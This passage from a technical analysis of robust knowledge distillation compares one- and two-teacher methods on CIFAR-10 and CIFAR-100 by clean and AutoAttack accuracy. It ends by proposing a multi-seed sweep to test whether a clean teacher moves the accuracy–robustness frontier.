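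This split of the credit is imprecise, because each step also changes the loss function, and adding the teachers in the opposite order might divide the credit differently. Still, in these tables only the robust teacher moves the frontier outward in the strict sense. The clean teacher may extend it. RSLAD's target for a clean image comes from the robust teacher, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 84.91%, so putting more weight on the clean loss probably can't take a student far past that figure. A clean teacher removes this limit, but so do correct labels, which the dataset already provides.

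### Joint Distillation and its weight sweep

Takahashi and colleagues published the closest thing to a matched test in July 2026. Their baseline, IBD, has one robust teacher, and Double and Joint Distillation each add a clean teacher. All three methods weight the adversarial loss by $\alpha$, normally 0.9.

With identical training settings on CIFAR-10, Joint Distillation gains 0.77 points of clean accuracy over IBD and 0.08 points under AutoAttack. In a second setup, with lighter regularisation and more PGD steps during training, it gains 0.76 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.39 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it gains 1.17 points and loses 0.25. Adding the clean teacher therefore raises clean accuracy by about one point and lowers robust accuracy by at most a few tenths of a point. B-MTARD gains much more clean accuracy but also loses much more robust accuracy.

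They also varied $\alpha$ for each method.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, one teacher | 0.85 | 83.65% | 52.07% |
| IBD, one teacher | 0.90 | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| IBD, one teacher | 0.95 | 83.19% | 51.76% |
| Double Distillation | 0.85 | 84.32% | 51.05% |
| Double Distillation | 0.90 | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Double Distillation | 0.95 | 83.69% | 51.45% |
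| Joint Distillation | 0.85 | 84.34% | 51.73% |
| Joint Distillation | 0.90 | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| Joint Distillation | 0.95 | 83.48% | 51.63% |

Three of the nine networks are undominated: IBD at a weight of 0.85, and Joint Distillation at 0.90 and 0.85. Joint Distillation dominates IBD when both use the usual weight of 0.90, but it doesn't dominate IBD at 0.85, IBD's best weight. Compared with IBD at 0.85, Joint Distillation has 0.69 points higher clean accuracy and 0.34 points lower robust accuracy.

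These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on adversarial images, so robust accuracy should rise with it, but it doesn't rise steadily for any of the three methods, and IBD is most robust at its lowest $\alpha$. This suggests random variation of a few tenths of a point, about the size of the gaps between the methods. Takahashi and colleagues also ran the IBD sweep in one setup and the two-teacher sweeps in the other, choosing whichever suited each method, so the comparison varies the setup as well as the teachers.

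The sweep's narrow range is the bigger limitation. The share of the label loss on clean images varies only from 5% to 15%, and IBD's clean accuracy changes by less than half a point. The sweep therefore doesn't show how IBD performs near B-MTARD's clean accuracy of about 88%.

### Adding balance to Joint Distillation

In one experiment, Takahashi and colleagues replaced the fixed $\alpha$ with B-MTARD's adaptive loss weights and added a temperature control. This experiment reaches further towards clean accuracy than their others and is the clearest test of whether balancing the teachers moves the frontier. If balancing resolves the conflict between the teachers, the student should gain clean accuracy and keep most of its robustness.

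| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| balanced Double Distillation | 85.12% | 50.37% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| balanced Joint Distillation | 86.77% | 47.14% |

Balanced Joint Distillation gained 2.75 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.75 points of robust accuracy, or 1.7 robust points lost per clean point gained. The ratio for Balanced Double Distillation was 1.3. Both ratios are higher than the 0.84 between RSLAD and B-MTARD, and the first is close to the 2.0 from changing the TRADES weight. In this method, balancing moved the student along a trade-off curve that got steeper towards the clean end.

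The experiment doesn't refute B-MTARD, because the experiment's temperature rule compares each teacher with the student, not with the other teacher. Zhao and colleagues' B-MTARD student, with 88.20% clean and 47.44% robust accuracy, also beats the balanced Joint Distillation student on both measures, although B-MTARD is simpler and uses no feature matching. The two papers used slightly different students and training recipes, which may explain part of the difference.

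The experiment undermines the idea that adding balancing improves any two-teacher method. The adaptive weights probably gave the clean teacher far more than its original 10% share, and that alone could account for most of the change in results.

### Larger students gain more

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may also depend on the student's capacity. Takahashi and colleagues trained students with 1, 5, 11 and 21 million parameters, using a clean teacher and a robust teacher with 46 million parameters each. The figures are percentage-point differences from IBD, with each method in its preferred setup.

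| Student's parameters | Double Distillation: clean | Double Distillation: AutoAttack | Joint Distillation: clean | Joint Distillation: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.69 | −0.74 |
| 5 million | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.16 | −0.71 |
| 11 million | +0.46 | −0.09 | +0.40 | +0.11 |
| 21 million | +1.04 | −0.04 | +1.15 | −0.16 |

With 21 million parameters, Double Distillation gains 1.04 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.04 points of robustness, or four images in 10,000. With 11 million parameters, Joint Distillation loses no robustness but gains only 0.40 points of clean accuracy. With 1 million parameters, Joint Distillation loses slightly more robustness than it gains in clean accuracy.

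The trend fits the explanation that a small student can't satisfy two very different teachers at once. The phone-sized student benefits least, which is a drawback because distillation is usually used for compression. The evidence is thin, since each figure appears to come from a single training run and the gain in clean accuracy doesn't grow steadily with student size for either method. Nobody has tested a student as large as its teachers, where the benefit should be largest if the trend holds.

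### The experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would compare two curves instead of two points. It would train the same student with the same robust teacher, attack, schedule and data, and change only the source of the labels for clean images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,Q(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\,T_r(x')\big)$$

$Q(x)$ is the label under test. In the single-teacher arm, $Q$ is the robust teacher's output on the clean image. In the two-teacher arm, it is the clean teacher's output, at a fixed temperature of about 2 so that the result doesn't depend on an adaptive rule. Each arm would run at the same six values of $\alpha$, for instance 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

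A third arm would use the correct label, smoothed to the same entropy as the softened clean teacher's label. This arm matters because the ResNet-56 clean teacher's labels are nearly hard before softening. If smoothed correct labels do as well, the student needs some clean supervision but not a second network to provide it.

The experiment needs several random seeds, and more where the clean teacher has influence. In Maroto and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across four runs was 0.13 to 0.17 points for students of one robust teacher. For students of one normally trained teacher, it was 0.61 points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.53 at $\alpha=0.6$. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and three seeds per arm, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so comparing a single pair of settings wouldn't be enough to confirm a one-point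 gain. Averaging the gap over a sweep of six settings would reduce the standard error to about 0.2.

Two arms, six weights and three seeds make 36 training runs. *CIARD* reports that a two-teacher run without teacher retraining takes 9.3 hours on one RTX 4090, so all 36 would take about 335 hours, or two weeks, on that card. The third arm would add a week.

The analysis should compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. Plotting average AutoAttack accuracy against average clean accuracy at every $\alpha$, with one curve per arm, gives the gap in robust accuracy wherever the curves overlap in clean accuracy. If the two-teacher curve is above the single-teacher curve by about a point or more across the overlap, the second teacher moves the frontier. If the curves coincide but the two-teacher curve continues to higher clean accuracy, the clean teacher only extends the range of available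 trade-offs. The third arm then shows whether correct labels extend it just as far.

Running the same sweep on a student with at least 20 million parameters would test the condition under which Takahashi and colleagues found a one-point gain with almost no tradeoff.
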